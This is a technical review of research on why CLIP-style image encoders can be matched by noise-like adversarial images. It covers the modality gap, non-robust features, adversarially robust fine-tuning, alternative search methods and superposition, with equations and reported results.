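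They take this as strong support for a close link between the gap and the vulnerability. But the collapse of the old images is less informative than it looks. For a given caption, the shift adds $\lambda\, x\cdot\Delta$ to each image's score, apart from the rescaling and terms that are the same for all images. With the MS-COCO figures, this term is about +0.08 for a typical photograph and about −0.12 for an image at the centre of the captions. The shift therefore penalises any image whose embedding has crossed to the text side, where the old searches led.

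The new searches are a fairer test, and their lower success rates suggest that the gap makes the attack easier. But a typical photograph outscores only about half of the others in its class, so an image that outscores 63 per cent of photographs across 25 classes is still a serious problem. Half of the gap also remained, so the experiment can't show what would happen with no gap.

Freiberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to assign noise and evolved fooling images to a special label, updating the fooling image during training. The model learned to reject noise and the original fooling image, but a new search still produced an image that scored about as well as real photographs.

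Their detector was more successful, classifying 99.01 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. They fine-tuned VGG19, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs, half of which they had altered with the third search method. Because the altered images all came from the same kind of search, this accuracy may not hold for static-like or evolved images, or against an attacker who optimises against the detector. Even at this accuracy, a database of a million genuine photographs would produce about 10,000 false alarms if errors were equally common on genuine and altered images. Chen and colleagues report 91 per cent accuracy for a simpler detector, which flags an image if its score falls sharply when it is converted to greyscale.

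### Why the gap can't explain matches to photographs

The argument fails when the target is a photograph. A photograph has a cosine of 1 with itself, so no other image can score higher. A noise image and a photograph are also both images and pass through the same encoder. When a search on ImageBind reaches a cosine of 0.98 with a photograph, the resulting embedding is very close to that of a real image, not in a region that images leave empty. The sparse edits on DINOv3 also worked without any modality gap.

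The gap between image and text embeddings explains why an image can match a real photograph's score more easily against a caption than against another photograph. A caption and its own photograph have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, while two unrelated photographs average 0.47.

Matching an image to text can move it away from real images in the embedding space. Freiberger and colleagues found that the cosine between their altered picture and the original was only 0.29, well below the average for unrelated photographs. They conclude that the optimised image had left the region of real images, although a person would still recognise the original. Their search also gave poor results when they limited the changes to 10 levels, which they take as further evidence that such images must leave that region. This evidence is weaker, because when Salman and colleagues matched photographs to single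 three-token comments, the largest change to any colour value averaged about 8 levels, though it averaged 18 to 23 for shorter comments. Some text matches on ImageBind therefore fit within the limit. Freiberger and colleagues may have needed larger changes partly because they were matching many captions at once, or because their search moved each colour value by a whole level per step.

The gap shows that photographs don't reach part of the joint space, but it doesn't explain why a small pixel change can move an embedding so far. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* shows the same sensitivity without using text. It starts with the embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings, which separate along the two directions in which the combined set varies most. The two groups stay separate after greyscale conversion, cropping and heavy downsampling, so for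 ordinary pictures these directions don't depend on exact pixel values.

Even so, the study's search moved the embeddings of four pictures by 0.21 to 0.47 within the plane of the two directions, while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 1.03 apart in CLIP, so the largest move covers nearly half that distance. The two directions come from one collection of paintings, and CLIP may be more or less sensitive along others. But the pictures in that collection differ most along these two directions, so the sensitivity extends to parts of the space that real images occupy.

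## What happens when the encoder or the search is changed

The encoder may respond steeply to faint pixel changes because they add non-robust features, which are faint patterns that help predict what real photographs show. If so, a noise image would contain real evidence for its target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed this explanation for image classifiers and tested it by training new networks on altered images. Two other kinds of experiment provide evidence on whether it holds for CLIP. One retrains the encoder to ignore faint changes, and the other keeps the encoder and changes the search.

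### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $h$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,h(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

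$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,h(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

A faint pattern can distinguish classes more reliably than a strong one, as in this small example based on a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse. Suppose each image consists of two measurements. The first averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is a faint texture that averages +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first measurement labels 84 per cent of images correctly, while one that uses only the texture labels 99.4 per cent correctly.

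If the two measurements vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives a weight of 1 for the first measurement and 125 for the texture. A typical dog scores 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. Lowering its texture by 0.1, a tenth of the ordinary variation in the first measurement, reduces the score to −5.25, so the classifier labels it a cat. An image with 0 for the first measurement and 0.05 for the texture has no visible sign of a dog but scores 6.25. The texture predicts dogs in photographs, but it predicts nothing when somebody sets it by hand.

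### Training on labels that look wrong

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a trained classifier and its training images. For each image, they picked a new class, changed the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the image to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with obvious dogs labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on this dataset and tested the network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

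They picked the new class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule, such as always changing "dog" to "cat". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test photographs. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine, so guessing would score about 10 per cent.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
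| Altered images, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule scores are lower but are stronger evidence that the network learned from more than visible content. The fixed rule paired every training picture's visible content with a wrong label, so a network that had learned from visible content would classify a clean dog image as a cat and score close to zero. In the random version, visible content could contribute some accuracy, because the pixel changes may slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Gabriel Goh that this effect accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

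A linear example shows how a new classifier can learn from such faint changes. Suppose the original classifier scores an image $x$ by $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds its learned weights. The most efficient small change towards class $t = \pm 1$ is a multiple of $w$, so the altered image is $x + t\varepsilon w$. If the new labels are random, multiplying each altered image by its label and averaging over many images cancels the original pictures and leaves $\varepsilon w$. A new classifier can therefore recover $w$, which works on clean photographs because the original classifier learned it from them. The calculation is the same if every $x$ is an image of static.

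If part of $w$ were useless, the new classifier would copy that part too, often with little loss of accuracy. High accuracy therefore shows only that the pixel changes contain some useful pattern, and they may also contain much that is useless.

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki extend the theory to a network with one hidden layer, trained on mutually orthogonal examples. They show that even changes to a few pixels contain enough information about the class for a new network to generalise in this setting. Their follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), proves a similar result for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. These networks are far simpler than CLIP, but given the few-pixel result, the sparse edits by Gupta and colleagues could also carry class information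 despite being small.

### The same test with matched representations

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is closer to the present question because it matches embeddings. For each training photograph $x$, they took a second photograph, chosen without regard to the label of $x$, and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the classifier's last hidden layer were close to those of $x$. With an ordinary classifier, the result mostly looked like the second photograph. They gave each result the label of the corresponding $x$ and trained a new network on these images. The new network had good accuracy on clean photographs but almost no resistance to adversarial changes.

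The result held when the new network had a different architecture from the first, so it is less likely that the matched images merely encode the first network's weights in a form that only a copy of that network could use. In this setting, a matched image contains information about its target that another network can learn and apply to real photographs. However, the classifiers were much smaller than CLIP, and the starting images were photographs rather than noise.

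Some adversarial changes don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fool a network, but a new network trained on them can't learn to classify clean photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) again finds good test accuracy after training on images with only non-robust features, but argues that the theory leaves out a second group of adversarial images, called adversarial bugs, which don't directly use such features.

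Goh pointed out a related weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature. The sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless pattern that is easy to change can count as a useful, non-robust feature. An attacker would change only the useless part, and the altered image would contain no evidence for its new class. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their new networks couldn't have generalised if all non-robust features were of this kind. That reply is sound for the images they trained on, but it doesn't automatically apply to a noise image matched on CLIP, since nobody can tell by looking whether the search changed a predictive pattern or a useless one.

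Transfer between networks offers some indirect evidence. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the fixed-rule images. This fits the theory's explanation of transfer, which is that networks relying on similar faint patterns should be vulnerable to the same images. The sparse canvases hardly transfer between encoders, so any predictive patterns they contain are mostly particular to one encoder.

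### Searching a robust encoder

If noise images work through non-robust features, an encoder trained to ignore faint changes should force the search to draw something visible. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests this with two methods of fine-tuning. One, called FARE, needs no labels. It takes the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ and trains a copy $\phi$ to minimise

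$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \rVert^2 .$$

One method trains a copy of the encoder to give every slightly altered photograph the embedding that the original encoder gives the unaltered one. The alterations could change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, set to 4 of the 255 brightness steps, and training made two passes through ImageNet. The other method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to keep matching altered photographs to their class names.

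The two-measurement example shows why this should work. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a small enough permitted change, robust training in their model keeps the class means but replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4},$$

where $1/\lambda$ shrinks to zero as the permitted change does. With $1/\lambda = 0.01$ as an illustration, the weight of the first measurement falls only from 1 to 0.98, while that of the texture falls from 125 to about 4. Lowering a typical dog's texture by 0.1 now leaves its score at about 0.8, so the classifier still answers "dog".

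The searches began from a grey image with random noise of up to 8 brightness levels either way. They ran for 500 steps and could move up to 100 units of pixel distance from the start. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, this limit lets each value change by about a quarter of the brightness range, which is enough for a picture with ordinary contrast.

The search produced noise on the standard CLIP encoder, a convolutional network with 640 numbers in each embedding, but recognisable reconstructions of the target photographs on the robust versions. These had the right subjects, colours and layout, and even some lettering. Different random starts changed small details, shifted the picture slightly or flipped it left to right. A robust version of DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3, also gave recognisable pictures, though often with a grid of square patches. When the target was a text, the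 robust CLIP encoders gave clear but less realistic pictures, and the researchers suspect the modality gap is the cause.

Robust training also brought the encoders closer to human judgement. In one test, people had judged which of two images looked more like a third. Standard CLIP matched their choices 87.2 per cent of the time, the FARE version 90.6 per cent and the TeCoA version 92.3 per cent. After adversarial changes of up to 4 brightness steps, agreement fell to 0, 74.3 and 81.9 per cent respectively.

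By contrast, the robust encoders classified unaltered images less accurately than the original encoders did on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The account by Ilyas and colleagues predicts such a loss, because robust training discards patterns that help to identify objects. But two passes of fine-tuning on ImageNet could lower accuracy on other kinds of image for unrelated reasons, so the loss only modestly supports the account.

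The robust encoder helps a good deal as a defence. In a test that found unsafe images by comparing them with labelled examples, standard CLIP recognised 91.6 per cent of unaltered unsafe images but only 4.2 per cent after changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The FARE version recognised 92.2 per cent of the unaltered images and 75.0 per cent of the altered ones. Large enough changes still reduced the robust encoders' accuracy to zero in the similarity test.

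### The objection that a robust encoder is a different function

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a picture found on a robust encoder shows what that encoder responds to but can't show which patterns the original uses. FARE keeps the two encoders similar on photographs, and the robust version still works with CLIP's text encoder. But FARE trains the encoders to agree only on photographs and images close to them, and a search starting from grey produces images outside that range.

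To measure how much the encoders differ, the researchers reconstructed 100 MS-COCO photographs with each one, then used every other encoder to compute the cosine similarity between each reconstruction and its target. The table gives the averages, excluding the TeCoA version.

| Encoder used in the search | Cosine on standard CLIP | On robust CLIP | On standard DINO | On robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
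| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Standard DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

On standard CLIP, the noise images reach a similarity of 0.99, while the robust encoder's recognisable pictures reach only 0.70. This supports the objection, because pictures that match well under the robust encoder are only mediocre matches under standard CLIP.

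CLIP's noise images have a cosine of only 0.07 with their targets on DINO, compared with 0.43 for the recognisable pictures from robust CLIP. If the noise images contained patterns that every good encoder uses, their cosine on DINO should have been much higher. These figures are best compared with each other, because there is no baseline for unrelated photographs. On the TeCoA version, noise images from CLIP score 0.64 and those from DINO score 0.66, but this is probably because most images have a high cosine with each other on that encoder.

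CLIP and DINO differ in training data, objectives and, in this comparison, architecture, so they may have learned different faint patterns that are all predictive. The low score therefore doesn't show that the patterns are useless. But as with the sparse canvases, the scores rule out a hidden picture that any encoder would recognise.

### Optimising at all resolutions

Changing only the search avoids the objection about retraining, because the encoder and its set of matching images stay exactly the same. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, used the same sum of layers as Fort and Whitaker's later work:

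$$x = x_0 + \sum_{r} U_r P_r ,$$

where $P_r$ is a layer of $r \times r$ pixels and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size. The search adjusts all the layers at once to raise the cosine with a text. By the chain rule, one small step then changes the image by

$$-\eta \sum_r U_r U_r^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla L(x)$$

instead of $-\eta\nabla L(x)$.

The matrices $U_r U_r^{\mathsf T}$ favour smooth changes. Suppose that enlarging the layer of 7 × 7 pixels turns each pixel into a block 32 pixels wide. This layer then multiplies the step by 1,024 for the part of the gradient that is constant within each block, and contributes nothing for any part that averages to zero within each block. The smooth enlargement that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used separates these parts less sharply but has the same tendency, so broad shapes grow quickly and fine speckle slowly. The finest layer can still represent every possible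 image, so a noisy match remains possible, but the search is less likely to reach it.

They added the parts of their method one at a time for the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". Adjusting only the full-resolution pixels produced complete noise. Adding random pixel noise at each step gave a hint of structure, and then also shifting the image randomly by a few pixels brought out the shapes of buildings. Adding all the resolutions made the picture fully recognisable.

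This is good evidence that the search matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the resolutions. It covers one text, and the resolutions were added last, after the random shifts had already made buildings visible. The later search by Fort and Whitaker doesn't isolate that effect either, because it combines all three parts.

The same approach changed the face in a painting of Isaac Newton into a recognisable Albert Einstein, Queen Elizabeth or Nikola Tesla, depending on the text. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a similar method to make pictures that misled commercial models of the time, including GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced. One showed a turtle that was mistaken for a cannon. Unlike the sparse canvases, these images worked on models that had not been used in the search.

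### Making the match survive random changes

Augmentation asks for a match that holds up when the image moves or changes colour. In Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, the search maximises

$$\cos\bigl(f(A(x)),\,t\bigr)$$

plus penalties for roughness and overall brightness, where $t$ is the embedding of a text and $A$ is a new random alteration at each step. The alterations rotate the image by up to 30 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its width, rescale it and vary its colours. Half of the time they also add Gaussian noise. The search runs on a batch of differently altered copies at once. It starts from random noise at 64 pixels wide and moves up to 128 and then 224 pixels, over 3,400 steps in total.

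A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions contributes little in this search. If the encoder's slope alternates between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next, shifting the image by one pixel reverses the sign of every contribution, so the contributions average to nearly zero over the shifts. A patch of colour 30 pixels wide, by contrast, contributes almost the same amount after the shift. Most of the sparse matches by Gupta and colleagues disappeared after a slight crop or blur, so a search of this kind would have rejected them.

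A search that starts from random noise can end in a recognisable picture. The finished pictures include named actors and a panda mixing chemicals in a laboratory. Most come from OpenAI's own ViT-B/16, one of the encoders on which Salman and colleagues matched photographs with barely visible changes.

Kazemi and colleagues also used a second CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to sort pictures made with ViT-B/16 into "man" and "woman". When the text specified the person's gender, the second model agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. This is a far easier task than picking one prompt out of 1,000, but the result shows that the content carries over to another encoder.

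Some of that content must come from the encoder, since neither the random alterations nor the penalties contain information about pandas. Comparisons between encoders also support this. Kazemi and colleagues obtained poor pictures from CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million image–text pairs and much better ones from OpenAI's model, which was trained on 400 million.

Raising a picture's cosine similarity with a text evidently doesn't give the picture the same neighbours as the text, even when the picture is recognisable. The words with embeddings nearest to the text "A beautiful landscape" included "scenic" and "mountains", but those nearest to the picture made from that text were mostly insults and obscenities. An automatic filter also flagged the picture as unsafe.

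Kazemi and colleagues report no search without augmentation, so their work can't show how much difference augmentation made. The robust-CLIP study comes closer to a direct comparison. Its plain search for an image matching a text gave noise on a standard encoder, while a search over 32 altered views at a time gave recognisable pictures on the same encoder. The optimiser and the number of steps also changed, so augmentation may not explain all of the improvement. The robust encoders still gave better pictures, with much less fine speckle.

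That study uses the plain search rather than the augmented one for its main results. This is reasonable for studying what software compares, because a search engine computes one embedding from one view of an image. The augmented search looks for a picture that does well on average over many views, which filters out matches that a shift of a few pixels would destroy. It is therefore more informative about whether the encoder has learned what an object looks like.

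### Diffusion priors

A diffusion model restricts the outcome further. While it turns noise into a natural picture, a second signal can steer its updates towards a target embedding. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 (2022) used a related approach, with a diffusion model trained to generate images from CLIP image embeddings. Its results look like photographs because it was trained on photographs.

Pictures that a generator makes from an embedding are weak evidence about the encoder, because the generator can add details the embedding never specified. If the embedding specifies a spaniel on grass, for example, the generator can fill in plausible fur, light and shadow. Comparing several pictures made from the same embedding helps separate what the embedding specified from what the generator added, since whatever varies between them probably came from the generator.

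Restricting the search may also lower the similarity it reaches. Freiberger and colleagues found one picture by searching through Stable Diffusion's image decoder and another by adjusting pixels freely. The decoder picture scored well below the other, but part of the difference may be because they used an evolutionary algorithm for the decoder and gradients for the pixels.

### One target, two kinds of picture

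When the target is a photograph, both natural and noisy images can match its embedding, since the photograph matches itself and the noise images from standard CLIP reach an average similarity of 0.99. The search determines which kind is found. A plain gradient search does not favor smooth or natural images, and by the volume argument, noisy matches should vastly outnumber the others.

The evidence is less complete when the target is a text. The static-like images by Salvatore and colleagues reached a cosine of 0.6. Kazemi and colleagues show recognisable pictures but don't give their cosines, and neither do Fort and Lakshminarayanan for the recognisable pictures in their step-by-step comparison. Recognisable pictures may also reach 0.6, or the highest scores may require a good deal of invisible pattern in the image. Scoring the finished pictures on the unmodified encoder, one view at a time,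 would settle this and take little computation.

A recognisable result also does not show that the encoder ignores faint patterns in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which favour natural-looking explanations can hide features that a model uses. Augmentation and coarse layers suppress such features in the search but do not remove them from the encoder, so they can still affect the embedding of any image.

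## Superposition: many weak features that add up to the target

The faint patterns in a matching noise image may affect the embedding because of how the encoder stores information, even if they predict nothing in real photographs. Interpretability researchers often treat a layer's output as a sum of directions, one for each image property the layer represents, such as fur or lettering. These properties are the layer's features, in a narrower sense than Ilyas and colleagues use. A layer with 512 dimensions can have only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature changes the readings of others.

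### How weak activations add up

Write $d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ for how strongly the image activates it. The layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i d_i$. The next layer measures feature $j$ by taking the dot product with its direction:

$$d_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with $j$.

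Suppose an image shows nothing of the target, so the target feature's activation is 0. The image activates 1,000 unrelated features at a strength of 0.02 each, and each of their directions overlaps the target feature's direction by 0.05. Their interference along that direction adds up to 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as much as the target feature would contribute at full strength.

An overlap of 0.05 is ordinary, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.044. But about half of all random overlaps are negative, and the example needs 1,000 positive ones. With random signs, the contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.03, positive or negative. Randomly sampled noise therefore shouldn't match a chosen target. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that white-noise embeddings form a featureless cloud. A search, however, can find the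 right combination without identifying any of the features, because it keeps changes that raise the similarity.

Photographs seldom cause this problem because they activate few features at once. If a photograph activates 20 unrelated features at full strength, with overlaps of 0.05 and random signs, the target's reading typically moves by about 0.22. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how a network can learn a negative bias that removes such small readings. With a bias of −0.5 and negative results set to zero, the photograph's reading becomes 0, while the real target and the noise image both read 0.5. The bias only needs to be large enough to remove the interference from ordinary images, and a search can find an image that produces more.

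### Toy models that control superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough for them to see every feature. The networks compress a list of numbers $x$ into a shorter list $Wx$, then approximate the original as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b)$. Each number in the input is one feature, and the researchers control its sparsity, the probability that it is zero.

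When features are usually active, the network represents only as many as it has dimensions, but when they are rarely active, it represents more by using directions that partly overlap. For example, if each of five features is zero 90 per cent of the time, a network with two dimensions represents them as five directions arranged in a pentagon. Overlap can add a great deal of capacity, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

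The matrix $W^{\mathsf T}W$ shows how an attack works. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only that feature's own input affects its output. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. An attacker can then change the first output by slightly raising or lowering many other inputs.

Elhage and colleagues limited the attack to a tenth of the average input's length and calculated the most damaging change for each feature. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. However, they varied superposition only by changing the sparsity of the data, which also changed the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the inputs should make the networks trained on sparser data look safer, because an attacker can exploit fewer active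 outputs. If they are right, it can't explain the rise in vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity, using a gradient attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. To test the reverse effect, they trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters too.

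### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

The third experiment by Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, a convolutional network for photographs. They knew of no way to set the amount of superposition in such a network, so they varied its robustness. They took versions trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each one's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders had smaller errors on the more robust versions.

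They interpret the smaller error as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. But Ilyas and colleagues' account also predicts simpler activations, because robust training discards non-robust features. The autoencoder would then have fewer features to capture, but the network would be robust because it had lost the non-robust features, not because the remaining ones overlapped less.

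Counts of active features give more specific support for superposition. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated an average of 126 dictionary features, and images altered by a many-step gradient attack activated 351. The superposition account predicts such a rise, but a one-step attack raised the count only to 128. Also, an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations might need many directions to approximate any unusual vector, even if the network doesn't use those directions as features.

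Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They measured superposition by estimating the number of features in a layer from how evenly its activity was spread over an autoencoder's dictionary, then dividing by the number of neurons. Adversarial training raised the feature count by up to a factor of two on two-class problems, but lowered it by up to 60 per cent on ten-class problems. The count tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the deeper ones.

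These results are compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks favour a reduction. The results do contradict the simple prediction that a network must give up superposition to become robust. The contradiction is weaker where a layer still has more neurons than features, because the layer can gain features without them having to overlap. The measure also counts features without showing how their directions are arranged.

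### Attacks through unrelated classes

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct manipulation. Its artificial task divides the input numbers into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then computes a score for each class. If there are fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions have to overlap. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct answer, which can be checked by recomputing the sums.

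Let $w_c$ be the direction for class $c$. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$ most efficiently, an attacker should change the inputs for class $c$ in proportion to

$$w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

If all the directions are perpendicular, this is zero for every class except $s$ and $t$, so the attacker can only raise the evidence for $t$ and lower the evidence for $s$. If the directions overlap, the inputs for unrelated classes also help, and the attack looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the directions.

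Gradient attacks matched this formula with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random changes. This agreement is expected with or without superposition, because the network is linear and the formula is its gradient.

The controls are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In another test, the researchers kept one class perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

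They also kept the number of dimensions at two and raised the number of classes from two to eight, which reduced accuracy under attack from 98.7 to 11.1 per cent. With ten classes and five dimensions, accuracy under attack was still 87.2 per cent, so the added difficulty of having more classes can't be the main reason for the drop.

Superposition is therefore enough to create vulnerability in these networks, but it isn't necessary. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked a network that performs modular addition using perpendicular features. Small changes still caused wrong answers by disturbing the wave-like patterns it uses in the calculation.

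### Tests on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then forced superposition into a vision transformer by adding a narrow linear layer just before its ten CIFAR-10 class scores. The table shows results for attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps. The last column measures how closely an attack's pattern across the uninvolved classes in the narrow layer matches the corresponding pattern in the input.

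| Width of the added layer | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with blur, noise and similar damage | Agreement of attack patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 |

The last column suggests that overlap in the narrow layer shapes the attacks. A ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which differ in design, showed the same trend. The researchers argue from the accuracy columns that lower capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on damaged images follows clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stays low throughout.

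But those columns are also evidence that superposition in the added layer is not the source of the vulnerability. A layer of width 10 has room for ten perpendicular class directions, yet the attack still reduces accuracy from 89.1 to 13.8 per cent. In the toy task, the same change stopped every attack. The earlier layers of the vision transformer must already be vulnerable, because of their own superposition or for some other reason. An earlier version of the experiment trained only the added layer, on top of a fixed vision transformer, and found that narrower layers made the network less robust relative to its clean accuracy. That trend disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network together.

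Evidence on CLIP itself is preliminary. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that autoencoder features cover concepts about ten times as well as CLIP's individual neurons do, and that 10 to 15 per cent of the features in deeper layers are steerable. These results would be expected if CLIP stores many features in shared dimensions, but they don't measure how much those features overlap.

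Stevinson and colleagues used similar autoencoders to study a CLIP ViT-B/32's activations for 10,000 photographs and their attacked versions. Each autoencoder had 49,152 features for a layer of 768 dimensions. When the researchers replaced the activations of one early or middle layer with the autoencoder's approximation, the model still classified 99 per cent of the clean photographs correctly, but only 1 or 2 per cent of the attacked ones. The autoencoder's features can therefore represent the attack, as the superposition account requires.

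The researchers describe this as a feasibility study. It used altered photographs rather than noise matched to a target, and it didn't vary the amount of superposition. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have manipulated superposition in CLIP or traced a matching noise image to the overlaps between CLIP's features. In the sparse search by Gupta and colleagues, the small gains per edit come from pixels. They resemble a sum of weak contributions, but they would look the same under any of the explanations.

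### Why the interference must arise before the final embedding

In the toy models, interference produces a false reading of one feature or class. To match a photograph, a noise image must produce nearly the same embedding, and no later readout can tell identical embeddings apart. Superposition can explain this match only if the interference happens in layers before the embedding.

This could begin with weak features like the 1,000 in the first example, which together give the layer's output a component of length 1 along the target direction. If the parts of their directions perpendicular to the target are unrelated to one another, those parts add up to a vector of length about 0.63. The output then has a cosine of about 0.85 with the target direction, although the image never activated the target feature. A layer that represents 5,000 features in 768 dimensions has at least 4,232 independent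 ways to change the feature activations without changing its output, because a wide matrix has a null space. Many weak features can therefore produce the same vector as a few strong ones.

If this happens in a middle layer whose readings feed a later "spaniel" feature, false readings that pass the bias activate "spaniel" just as a real dog would. Nothing in that activation shows that it came from interference. Gorton and Lewis point out that errors can also build up across layers, because false activations in one layer become inputs that interfere in the next.

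The account still has to explain how the rest of the embedding comes to match. A photograph's embedding also reflects its background, colours and style, so the search has to imitate many features at once while the leftover activity fades or cancels. Pixels offer far more freedom than that requires. The toy experiments don't test whether such a search works, because none of them matched a whole vector. Elhage and colleagues attacked one feature at a time, Gorton and Lewis increased the total reconstruction error, and Stevinson and colleagues changed the winning class.

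Captions are an easier case because the similarity score is a dot product with the caption's embedding, so it measures the image's embedding along only one direction. The embeddings of Salvatore and colleagues' noise images are still 53° from those of their captions, so most of each image's embedding can differ from its caption's. Interference in the final embedding could therefore be enough to produce the score.

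### Whether the pattern is evidence for the target

The superposition and non-robust-feature accounts both predict that a successful search should produce something like noise. They differ on whether that noise contains patterns that predict the target in real photographs. Under superposition, it doesn't have to. For example, if a feature for glazed pottery happens to overlap the spaniel direction, adding traces of glaze to the image moves its embedding in the spaniel direction, even though glaze is not evidence of a spaniel in any photograph.

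The retraining experiments by Ilyas and colleagues seem to support the view that attacks add real evidence of the target, since new networks trained on attacked images learned to classify clean photographs. Gorton and Lewis respond that attacks contain interfering combinations of individually useful circuits. Their explanation needs a further step, because traces of glaze labelled "spaniel" would teach a new network about spaniels only if glaze and spaniels were also related in the data or in the new network.

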